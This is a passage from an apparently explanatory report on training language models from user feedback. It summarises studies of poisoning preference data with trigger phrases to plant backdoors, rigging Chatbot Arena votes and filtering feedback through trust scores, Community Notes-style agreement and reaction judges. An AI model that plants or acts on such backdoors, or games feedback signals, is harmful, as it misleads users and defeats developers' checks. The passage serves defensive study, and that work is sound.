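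A reward model trained on the clean Anthropic data preferred the planted text to the dataset's own good answers 22% of the time, compared with 88% after the attack. On the Reddit data, the rate rose from 65% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% and 73%, so the usual test of a reward model did not reveal the attack.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then had a language model write many answers and trained it on those the reward model scored highest. In most cases, one round of this training at least doubled how often the model produced the intended text. The language model's supervised fine-tuning data had also included the planted responses. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack.

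Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 open models in *PoisonBench*. They altered 3% of the preference pairs so that a short, ordinary-looking phrase at the end of a prompt would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. After DPO, the average increase in such mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in one model to 82 in another. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the increase was 8 points in the smallest, 78 in the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 in the one with 32 billion. The larger Yi model was slightly more resistant than the smaller one.

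Fu and colleagues also tried to make models less helpful or less harmless whenever the phrase appeared, by swapping the good and bad responses in some pairs. They tested the noise-corrected DPO loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed for flipped labels, but it reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. The correction assumes every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, but the attacker had mislabeled only pairs whose prompts contained the phrase.

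The newest of these experiments had weaker results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who publish data that improves benchmark scores, so that developers have a reason to use it. With supervised fine-tuning, the attacks succeeded in 82% to 100% of tests. With DPO, the researchers tried to make models speak negatively about AI whenever the subject came up. Poisoning 10% of the preference pairs raised the rate of negative answers only from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

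Both models had learned the planted preference. After training, they gave the negative response a higher probability than its neutral counterpart in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but they seldom wrote such responses. Since DPO rewards only the gap between two responses, a model can learn which one is preferred without becoming likely to write either. This may also be why DPO weakened the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. But DPO isn't dependable protection, since Fu and colleagues' attack worked with DPO and a smaller share of poisoned pairs. Mentioning a name after a fixed phrase is probably easier to learn than being negative about a whole subject.

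### Attacks on two stages of training

Testing each stage of training separately can make a pipeline look safer than it is. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models comply with harmful requests that contained a certain phrase. They could poison the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the preference data used afterwards, or both.

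Poisoning only the supervised examples worked at first, but clean preference training then reduced the success rate to nearly zero. In the smallest model tested, poisoning only the DPO data succeeded completely at 2% of the pairs but not at lower percentages. Poisoning only a reward model's training data failed even at 5%.

Attacks that poisoned both the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data worked much better. When 0.5% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning were poisoned (about 22 of 4,500), DPO attacks came close to full success with no more than 1% of the preference pairs poisoned. With a reward model, two attacks that had each failed alone succeeded when combined. Clean preference training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without removing it, and a little poisoned preference data could bring it back.

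Sanderson and colleagues assumed that attackers can write or relabel examples, so their percentages don't carry over to people who click thumbs up or down. The interaction still matters for user feedback, because a company that uses edits for supervised fine-tuning and ratings for preference training lets the same person influence both stages, and each contribution could look harmless on its own.

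### Whether the number or the share matters

Even at a large company, whether honest feedback outweighs a few hundred false ratings depends on what the honest feedback is about.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of whether clean training text dilutes the effect of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for larger models, and included documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's.

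Souly and colleagues found much the same in supervised fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In all these tests the attacker wrote the training text and used a trigger, so the figure of 250 can't be used to estimate how many false ratings an attacker would need. Further clean training slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and the researchers didn't show any attack surviving the full training of a commercial model.

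*LLM Hypnosis* uses ratings to test whether an attack still works when diluted with ordinary data. The researchers mixed 100 malicious examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The resulting model chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% for the untouched model. Hillel and colleagues argue that the high starting point makes the result conservative, but it could equally mean that the model's answers on the subject were uncertain and easy to change.

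They argue that dilution failed because the false ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other things and doesn't counteract them. For example, ratings of recipes and spreadsheet formulas contain no evidence about yesterday's share prices, however many there are.

This suggests that an attack's effect depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on the same question. Suppose an attacker submits 200 ratings in favour of a false claim about a small manufacturer, and 40 honest users rate the claim as wrong. The claim then has 83% approval, however many ratings the AI company collects on other subjects. If the claim were about a famous product and 4,000 honest users had rated it as wrong, it would have less than 5% approval. The dilution test resembles the small manufacturer's case, because nobody marked the false headlines as wrong except by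 chance.

Attackers also have an advantage because most users rarely rate messages. Honest users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on one message in a thousand. At that rate, an attacker who puts a heart on 200 messages leaves as many hearts as honest users leave on 200,000. Limiting how much feedback one account can contribute would reduce this advantage.

*PoisonBench* found that each additional percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplied Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla by about four. But it kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number of poisoned pairs rose along with their share, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

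Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from a user called Michael and all answered with real but outdated names from an 1838 book. Earlier work had shown that training on such names can lead a model to answer other questions like someone from the 19th century. Here, at most 10% of answers to Michael showed that style. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate for Michael rose to 72% in one model and 77% in the other, but stayed low for everyone else.

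The likely reason is that the 600 examples alone gave the model no way to tell whether the old-fashioned names went with Michael or with questions about birds, and the clean examples resolved that ambiguity. Unrelated data weakened the effect in Clarke and colleagues' tests, which used supervised fine-tuning on small models. The effect depends on a trigger, so it is relevant to attacks aimed at particular users or topics rather than at everyone. Because the effect may appear only when clean examples are added, a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

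### False votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers and their supporters have a motive to cheat. The site has also published many of its votes together with the conversations, and developers have trained reward models on them, so a false vote can affect those models as well as the ranking.

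*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word counts could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models, even though the models' names are hidden to prevent people from voting for a favourite. When the researchers simulated the attack on past voting records, raising the second-place model to first took about 700 false votes, and raising the fifth-place model to first took about 3,100.

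Casting those 3,100 votes would have required about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model appeared in only a small fraction of the comparisons. No one could do that by hand, but a program running many accounts might. The researchers worked with the site to add defences such as logins and stronger checks against bots.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack, which also uses votes in comparisons where the promoted model doesn't appear. This works because Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, which links all the models through their shared opponents. Suppose model A has met only model B and beaten it 60% of the time. The formula then puts A's score 0.41 above B's. If false votes in B's other matches raise B's score by 0.1, A's score also rises by 0.1, even though none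 of those votes involved A.

In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, Min and colleagues could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of false votes. Voting only in comparisons that included that model was far less efficient, since any one model appeared in about 1% of comparisons.

Neither team trained a model on the manipulated votes, so the effect on training is uncertain. Votes that favour one model regardless of its answers would train a reward model to prefer that model's style, including the length and formatting of its answers, but not necessarily any particular claim. To promote a particular claim, an attacker would have to concentrate the votes on a single subject, where few honest votes would offset them.

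### Known attacks on real products

The attempts on Gmail's filter show that people organize false feedback against a product when they can profit from it. There is less evidence that they do this to language models that companies offer to the public. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that attackers could gradually shift a model's behaviour by manipulating AI companies' feedback systems, without breaking into the companies' computers. Hillel and colleagues studied this kind of attack but cite no real case. Chatbot Arena stated in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. Tay is the usual example, but it isn't clear that training was involved.

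None of this rules out attacks that nobody has noticed or made public. Outsiders can't inspect a company's feedback logs, and a successful attack on an obscure subject might change only a handful of answers a day. Even a company that found its model repeating a false claim would have trouble telling whether the ratings that caused this were malicious or sincerely mistaken.

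## Filtering and weighting feedback automatically

Developers can limit the damage from malicious and mistaken ratings even when they can't tell the two apart. Automatic filters evaluate feedback based on the account that sent it, who else agrees with it, or how the user reacted. They either discard suspicious feedback or give it less weight. Stricter filters lose more of the correct feedback.

### Limits on each account

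The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings from each account are used to train the next version of the model. The main attack in *LLM Hypnosis* used 200 false ratings, which one person could enter in an afternoon. With a limit of five ratings per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. With a limit of one rating per account on each subject, the attacker needs 200 accounts, because all the false ratings concern the same claim.

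These numbers deter attackers only if accounts are hard to get. A program can easily open 40 accounts that require only an email address. The first contributors to Birdwatch, the pilot version of X's fact-checking system Community Notes, needed a phone number from a trusted US carrier, two-factor login and a year without rule violations, as Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch*.

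A cap also discards honest ratings. Suppose 1,000 users rate two answers each and 50 enthusiasts rate 100 each. Without a cap, the enthusiasts supply 5,000 of the 7,000 ratings. With a cap of five ratings per person, they supply 250 of 2,250, so the sample reflects ordinary users much better but is less than a third as large. The developer could instead keep all 100 of an enthusiast's ratings and give each a weight of 0.05, which limits that person's total influence to that of five ratings without discarding any.

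An attacker with 40 accounts will probably use them all in similar ways, so developers also look for accounts that behave alike. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), one of X's defences is to search for cliques of raters. Two users who each rate 20 of 10,000 notes at random would have 0.04 notes in common on average, so an overlap of 15 is hard to explain by chance. But people don't choose notes at random. Birdwatch contributors were more likely to rate notes on posts by people they followed, so two honest fans of the same writer can appear to be colluding. The search would also miss 200 real people who organize in a group chat and each use an old account to rate one answer.

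A chatbot company could also give a new account's ratings little weight until the account has a good record. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at X, which limits how many notes outside AI programs can propose. A new program must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful minus the number they found unhelpful, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An attacker could get around a similar weighting of chatbot ratings by rating honestly for a month first.

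### Trust scores from a user's record

To score a user's record, the company has to estimate which past ratings were right. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using messages that users had marked safe or unsafe. They compared each person's labels with the predictions of a model trained on other labels.

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts.
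2. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and have it predict the labels.
3. Give each label a trust score, which is lower the more the classifier disagrees with it.
4. Remove the labels with low scores and train the final classifier on the rest.

Let $y$ be 1 if the user marked a message unsafe and 0 if safe, and let $p$ be the classifier's probability that it is unsafe. The trust in that label is

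$$t = y\,p + (1-y)(1-p).$$

One version of the method also uses $\bar t$, the average trust in the same user's other labels, and scores each label $\alpha t + (1-\alpha)\bar t$. Suppose the classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being unsafe, but two users both mark it safe, so $t$ is 0.1 for each label. One user's other labels average 0.8 and the other's average 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two labels score 0.45 and 0.15, and a cutoff of 0.3 would keep the first and remove the second.

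Ju and colleagues tested several filters on small sets of 200 messages, about ten per simulated user. Half of the users were honest and half were trolls. The table gives the final classifier's error rate.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who flip 80% of labels | Trolls who mark everything safe | Trolls who send only disguised unsafe messages, marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
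| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious labels worked best against most kinds of troll, and it did little harm when everyone was honest. But when trolls flipped labels, only 54% of the examples it removed were ones it should have removed.

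Every filter in the table raised the error rate against the trolls in the last column, whose unsafe messages contained no obvious warning signs such as swearing. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nobody else had labelled such messages correctly, so the classifier had nothing to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because by their own count removing suspicious users caught 63% of these trolls' examples and no honest ones, yet gave the highest error rate. Someone giving false ratings to answers about an obscure company would have a similar advantage, because few honest users rate those answers.

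Meta planned to use these filters on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give a message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down brought up a list of reasons (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Filtering the real ratings helped only slightly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a reward model on these ratings, and it classified 80.7% of test messages correctly. Removing users who disagreed too often with its predictions raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on about a quarter as many labels from paid annotators scored 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2%. The comparison favours the annotators, because the test used only messages on which three annotators had agreed.

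Hostile users' ratings were fairly good. In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. Annotators agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up ratings in those conversations and 92% in the others. A company that ignored ratings from everyone who insulted its chatbot would therefore lose many sound ones.

Trust scores are poor at catching bad feedback from people who are usually honest. Someone who rates 19 recipes fairly and then approves one false claim still has an excellent record. The scores can also penalize experts. Suppose a chatbot keeps giving an outdated dose for a drug and most users approve. If a pharmacist marks those answers wrong, her ratings conflict with the predictions of a classifier trained on everyone else's ratings, so her trust score falls with each correction.

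### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts on X, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful, so extra votes from one side aren't enough. It works out the viewpoints from the ratings, using a method called matrix factorization. Wojcik and colleagues give the formula for the predicted rating of note $n$ by user $u$:

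$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The number $\mu$ reflects how often people rate notes helpful in general, and $i_u$ is how lenient this user is. The user's viewpoint $f_u$ and the note's viewpoint $f_n$ are positions on one scale, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. In the original version, X showed notes with an $i_n$ of at least 0.40.

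In an invented example, 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, and $\mu$ is 0.3.

| | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Total | $f_n$ | $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 72 | 8 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the votes. Viewpoint explains most of note A's support, so X doesn't show the note. X does show note B, which has fewer votes but equal support from both groups.

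If the smaller group never rated note A, its 90 approvals could reflect either real helpfulness or a shared viewpoint. The loss that fits the numbers settles this. Write $e$ for the gap between an actual rating and its prediction. With the weights used in 2022, the loss is

$$\sum e^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2).$$

Explaining votes by helpfulness was therefore penalized five times as heavily as explaining them by viewpoint. Fitting the 90 approvals requires $i_n + f_n = 0.7$, and the penalty is smallest with 0.12 for helpfulness and 0.58 for viewpoint, so even unanimous support from one side leaves the note far below the threshold.

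Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed its users to compare matrix factorization with an earlier rule that required 84% of votes to be "helpful". People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the earlier rule. Supporters of both main US parties also found the new method's notes more helpful, and the gain was larger among Republicans.

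The original system also filtered raters. After a first calculation, it kept only those whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts at least 66% of the time. This rule and a similar one for note writers removed about half of the raters and ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes rules under which someone who marks a note helpful can still be penalized if the final verdict is "not helpful". This discourages careless rating but also gives people a reason to guess the verdict instead of giving their own opinion.

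X now recalculates the scores every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). The penalty on $i_n$ currently has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. In a simplified case where people of all viewpoints approve and $\mu$ is 0.3, $n$ real ratings give a score of about $0.7n/(n+9)$, so a note needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty stops a few fake accounts from getting a note shown, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings.

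Another weakness is that X places viewpoints on a single scale. It does this to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones), and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X expects to add more scales as the data grow. For now, a dispute between doctors and patients could go unnoticed if both groups are politically mixed. An attacker could also build up accounts with opposite voting records and then have both sets approve the same note.

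Correct notes can fail too, if one side rejects accurate evidence. And when a minority needs something that the majority doesn't, the method may not favour either option. In the earlier example of students asking about college, 80 preferred an answer without the paragraph on grants and 20 needed that paragraph, so neither answer has support from both groups.

Chatbot companies can't easily copy this system because it depends on many people rating the same item. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else rates it. The company would have to show the same answer to many people or group similar answers together, but the small differences between grouped answers may be what users are reacting to.

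### Training models to write notes

Developers can also use these ratings to train models that write notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed a reward model that predicts how different types of users would rate a note. The developer would calculate $i_n$ from the predicted ratings and use it as the reward. Rewarding the average predicted rating would be simpler, but it could favour notes that please only the largest group.

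Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI have since trained models on Community Notes data, though they don't say whether they used this reward. One is a version of the language model Grok, trained to write notes like those people had found helpful. Another version predicts whether raters will find a draft helpful, and the system drops drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. A simpler model tracks each note's ratings after publication, counted separately for three ranges of viewpoint, and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings.

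In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the raters' votes. These figures don't show how much the training on ratings helped, because the system also uses an ordinary version of Grok, chooses promising posts and discards weak drafts. Human raters still decide which notes X shows, so a note that the prediction model overrates also has to convince people.

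### Raters who exaggerate

Anyone who knows how a company combines ratings can exaggerate to get more influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who report false preferences to pull the model towards what they want. One of its examples, adapted here, has two possible answers and two raters: Ana, who cares only about detail, and Ben, who cares only about warmth.

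| | Detail | Warmth | Benefit to Ana | Benefit to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

If Ana and Ben are both honest, the developer trains the model to give answer A. But if Ana pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, answer A appears to be worth nothing to her, its average falls to 0.25, and the developer chooses answer B. Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. The loss functions that correct for random flips don't help here, because Ana's false feedback is all biased in the same direction.

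Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with $k$ raters, any method that never rewards lying may deliver only $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The second proof uses a theorem that any voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

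One compromise is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each quality. Suppose five raters value warmth at 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the last one claims 9 instead of 0.9, the average jumps from 0.52 to 2.14, but the median stays at 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the policy whose worst result across the plausible medians is best.

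This still leaves a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons. The limit on how much quality the method loses is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa\,k\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities, $n$ is the number of comparisons from each rater, and $\kappa$ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the best policy's answers. With ten times as many raters, each would have to give 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. Few chatbot users would do that. The formula is an upper limit, though, so the real loss could be much smaller.

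A median also does not reflect strong needs in a minority. The 80 students each lose 1 point from the paragraph on grants and the 20 each gain 10, so the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the median is a loss of 1. The median removes the advantage of exaggerating because it gives no extra weight to strong ratings, including honest ones.

### Judging the user's reaction

A filter can also use the user's reaction to select which attempts to train on. Kongsilp tested such filters with nightly training over 127 simulated "lives", each lasting 14 days to a year. In most of them, a model with 0.6 billion parameters handled 30 requests a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The nightly training also repeated recent examples, and Kongsilp compared different judges for choosing new ones. A regular test on 50 other shopping tasks scored the model from 0 to 100.

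In the first experiment, the simulated customers reacted plainly to what the model had bought.

| Judge | What it used | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the customer chose, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the customer's words | 23 |
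| None (no training) | – | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. Those that also read the customers' words averaged 45 after a week. In a separate year-long run, such models peaked at about 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while a model trained on true outcomes finished at 61. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the model got a second try after a failure with every judge except the true-outcome one.

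A separate small model, the reader, saw only the request and the customer's reaction. It did better at first, with its first version averaging about 40 after 14 days with the plain customers. Kongsilp then made the customers more realistic: some were vague, and others gave up politely. With the second version of the reader, three of the five lives collapsed to between 0 and 3, while the other two reached 55 and 57. In one of the three, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt full marks with 92% confidence.

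The collapse was so complete partly because the task was simple. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps. Training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the quality of the purchases hardly changed. The collapsed models bought something in 4% of tasks. The score therefore mostly measures whether the model had learned to finish a purchase. A more varied skill might not be lost so suddenly.

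### A filter that can abstain

The third version first looked for a clear verdict, and didn't count sarcasm, hesitation, silence or thanks for the effort as one. If the reader was at least 80% confident that the verdict was clear, it then judged whether the result was good, and needed at least 70% confidence in that judgment. If its confidence was too low at either step, the model learned nothing from the attempt.

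On 2,622 recorded reactions, the new version mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8% for the previous one. It also recognized fewer real approvals, accepting 59% of plain ones instead of 70%. The test somewhat favors the new version because Kongsilp had built that version in response to the earlier collapse, and its labelling guide included a reaction almost identical to the loafers shopper's.

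After two weeks, four of the five lives with this filter scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 for models trained on true outcomes. The fifth had learned on the first night from one attempt in which it politely gave up, and it fell to 0. The other four then declined to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failed attempts, but the filter discarded almost nine in ten of their successful attempts. This left them two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes.

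A shortage of good lessons may have caused this decline, although lives in the earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If that model also declined, the shortage would be the likely cause.

### How wrong lessons build up

Across 97 of the 14-day lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the true-outcome lives). The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures for the judge to choose from.

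A filter with fixed error rates shows how this works. Suppose it accepts 50% of successful attempts and 2% of failed ones.

| Model's success rate | Share of lessons that are failures |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 2% | 66% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but a weaker model produces fewer successes for it to accept. If bad lessons weaken the model further, the next night's lessons will be worse. A filter that looks safe when a company first tests it can therefore fail later if the model gets worse for some other reason.

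The first night gives better evidence of causation than the correlation, because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Among the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. With at most six lessons that night, one mistake could make up much of the training. Larger batches would dilute a single mistake, but not one the filter makes repeatedly.

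### When the customer can't see the result

In Kongsilp's customer service experiment, models handled airline and retail requests, and customers couldn't see whether the database had changed correctly. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and sincerely thanked it, although it hadn't done so. The filter correctly classified the thanks as clear positive feedback, so the failed attempt was used as a training example.

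Only 47 of the 232 conversations accepted for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model were real successes, and the other 80% taught it to repeat failures. Its average test score fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. A stricter confidence threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the customers really were satisfied, even when the task had failed. The judge needed to check the database, and it's hard to see what else would have worked.

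Training on true outcomes also lowered the average, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those training examples came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded more often. Its airline score rose, but its retail score fell, as did its score on telecom, which it never practised. The size of the decline is uncertain because the experiment had only three lives per condition and no untrained model for comparison. But the imbalance makes sense, because a filter that keeps only successes gives the model the least practice on the tasks it does worst.

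### Correct feedback from unusual users

Strict filters do the most harm to people whose feedback is correct but differs from everyone else's. Suppose 5% of users rely on screen readers, which turn text into speech, and find the chatbot's tables almost unusable. Half of the answers they rate contain a table. They mark those answers down while most other users like them, but they agree with the majority about the rest. Their ratings match the majority's only 50% of the time, so a filter that requires 66% agreement would remove all their feedback, including their ratings of answers without tables. The next model may then use even more tables.

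Filters that accept only clear verdicts can also discard feedback from people who complain indirectly. Such a filter would keep "Wrong" but drop "Thank you, perhaps I'll try another way." If politeness varies by culture or age, the model will learn mostly from the groups that complain bluntly.

Giving suspicious feedback a low weight instead of deleting it helps only a little if the majority is large. Recording what the filter removes and comparing removal rates across subjects is more useful. If the filter discards 5% of ratings overall but 40% of the complaints about tables, the tables could have a real problem that most users don't notice. A coordinated attack could produce the same pattern, with many accounts giving the same unpopular verdict on one subject. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but listening to a few of the tables through a screen reader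 probably would be.

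## Choosing between automatic training, human review and rejection

A person who investigates a complaint can often settle what an automatic filter can't, but a company that receives millions of ratings can investigate only a few of them. It has to train on most of the rest without human review or discard them. Triage is the sorting of feedback into automatic training, human review and rejection. Before triage, the company must exclude any feedback it doesn't have permission to use.

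### Permission to train

Developers of most large assistants train on individual users' chats unless the user opts out. Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot* reports that researchers reviewed six developers' policies and found that all six used chats for training by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes such a policy for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Microsoft lets users of its consumer assistant, Copilot, opt out. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has also trained on data from individual users of its own Copilot, a coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data include the suggestions that programmers accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

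Anthropic asks each user whether it may train its models on their data. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing Claude users until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude. Users still had this choice under the changes that took effect in July 2026, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Opting out of training often doesn't cover conversations that the user rates. If someone who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in ChatGPT, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. X has the same rule for its assistant, Grok, and advises people who object not to send feedback. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

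When users of Google's assistant, Gemini, turn off the Keep activity setting, Google doesn't train on their chats. But if they then submit feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who reports a bad recipe may therefore also share questions about a rash from earlier that day. Specially trained teams review the collected material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

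These terms affect what the training data contain. A person who has opted out contributes only rated conversations, so the company can't compare those with that person's ordinary chats. OpenAI and GitHub exclude business customers by default, so the data include little from company accounts, where people probably do much of their most demanding work.

OpenAI also takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic separates ratings from the user's ID before using them. Separating the IDs protects users but makes it harder to use trust scores and account limits, which depend on knowing which ratings came from the same person. A company could apply the scores and limits before separating the IDs, or replace each ID with a random code.

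Masking names can remove the information in a correction. If a user points out that Raymond Gosling, not Rosalind Franklin, took the X-ray photograph of DNA known as Photo 51, and software replaces both names with the same placeholder, the model can't learn from the correction who took the photograph.

If a user later deletes a conversation, Anthropic doesn't use it in future training. Google keeps chats that a person has reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. In either case, deletion doesn't change a model that has already trained on the conversation.

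### A rule for a single item

For each complaint or correction that remains, the choice depends on four numbers. Let $q$ be the chance that the item is wrong, $L$ the harm of training on it if it is, $v$ the value of training on it if it's right, and $c$ the cost of having someone review it. (An item counts as wrong here if it is true only for the user who sent it.) Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. The expected results are then

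$$\text{train: } (1-q)v - qL, \qquad \text{review: } (1-q)v - c, \qquad \text{reject: } 0.$$

Automatic training and human review both keep the value of a correct item, $v$. The only difference is that automatic training carries an expected harm of $qL$, while review costs $c$. The company should therefore train automatically when $q$ is below $c/L$. Otherwise, it should review the item if $v(1-q)$ is more than $c$, and reject it if not.

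Take a review that costs 2 and an item that is worth 5 if right, in any common unit. If a mistaken complaint about style does harm of 4 and a mistaken medical correction does harm of 200, the rule gives these limits:

| | Train automatically | Review | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style complaint | $q$ below 50% | 50% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Medical correction | $q$ below 1% | 1% to 60% | Above 60% |

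If each item has a 30% chance of being wrong, reviewing either one is worth 1.5 on average. Training on them unchecked is worth an average of 2.3 for the style complaint and −56.5 for the medical correction. The limit for rejection is the same in both rows because a perfect review prevents the harm, however large.

Nobody can measure the harm of a bad medical lesson precisely, but a rough estimate is enough to apply the rule. Halving the estimate of 200 raises the limit for automatic training from 1% to 2%, and doubling it lowers the limit to 0.5%. Either way, almost every medical correction needs a review. The estimate matters more for style complaints, where raising the harm from 4 to 8 lowers the limit from 50% to 25%.

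The chance of error, $q$, is harder to estimate for a single item. The failures in Kongsilp's shopping simulation showed that a classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of $q$ unless someone has compared it with real error rates.

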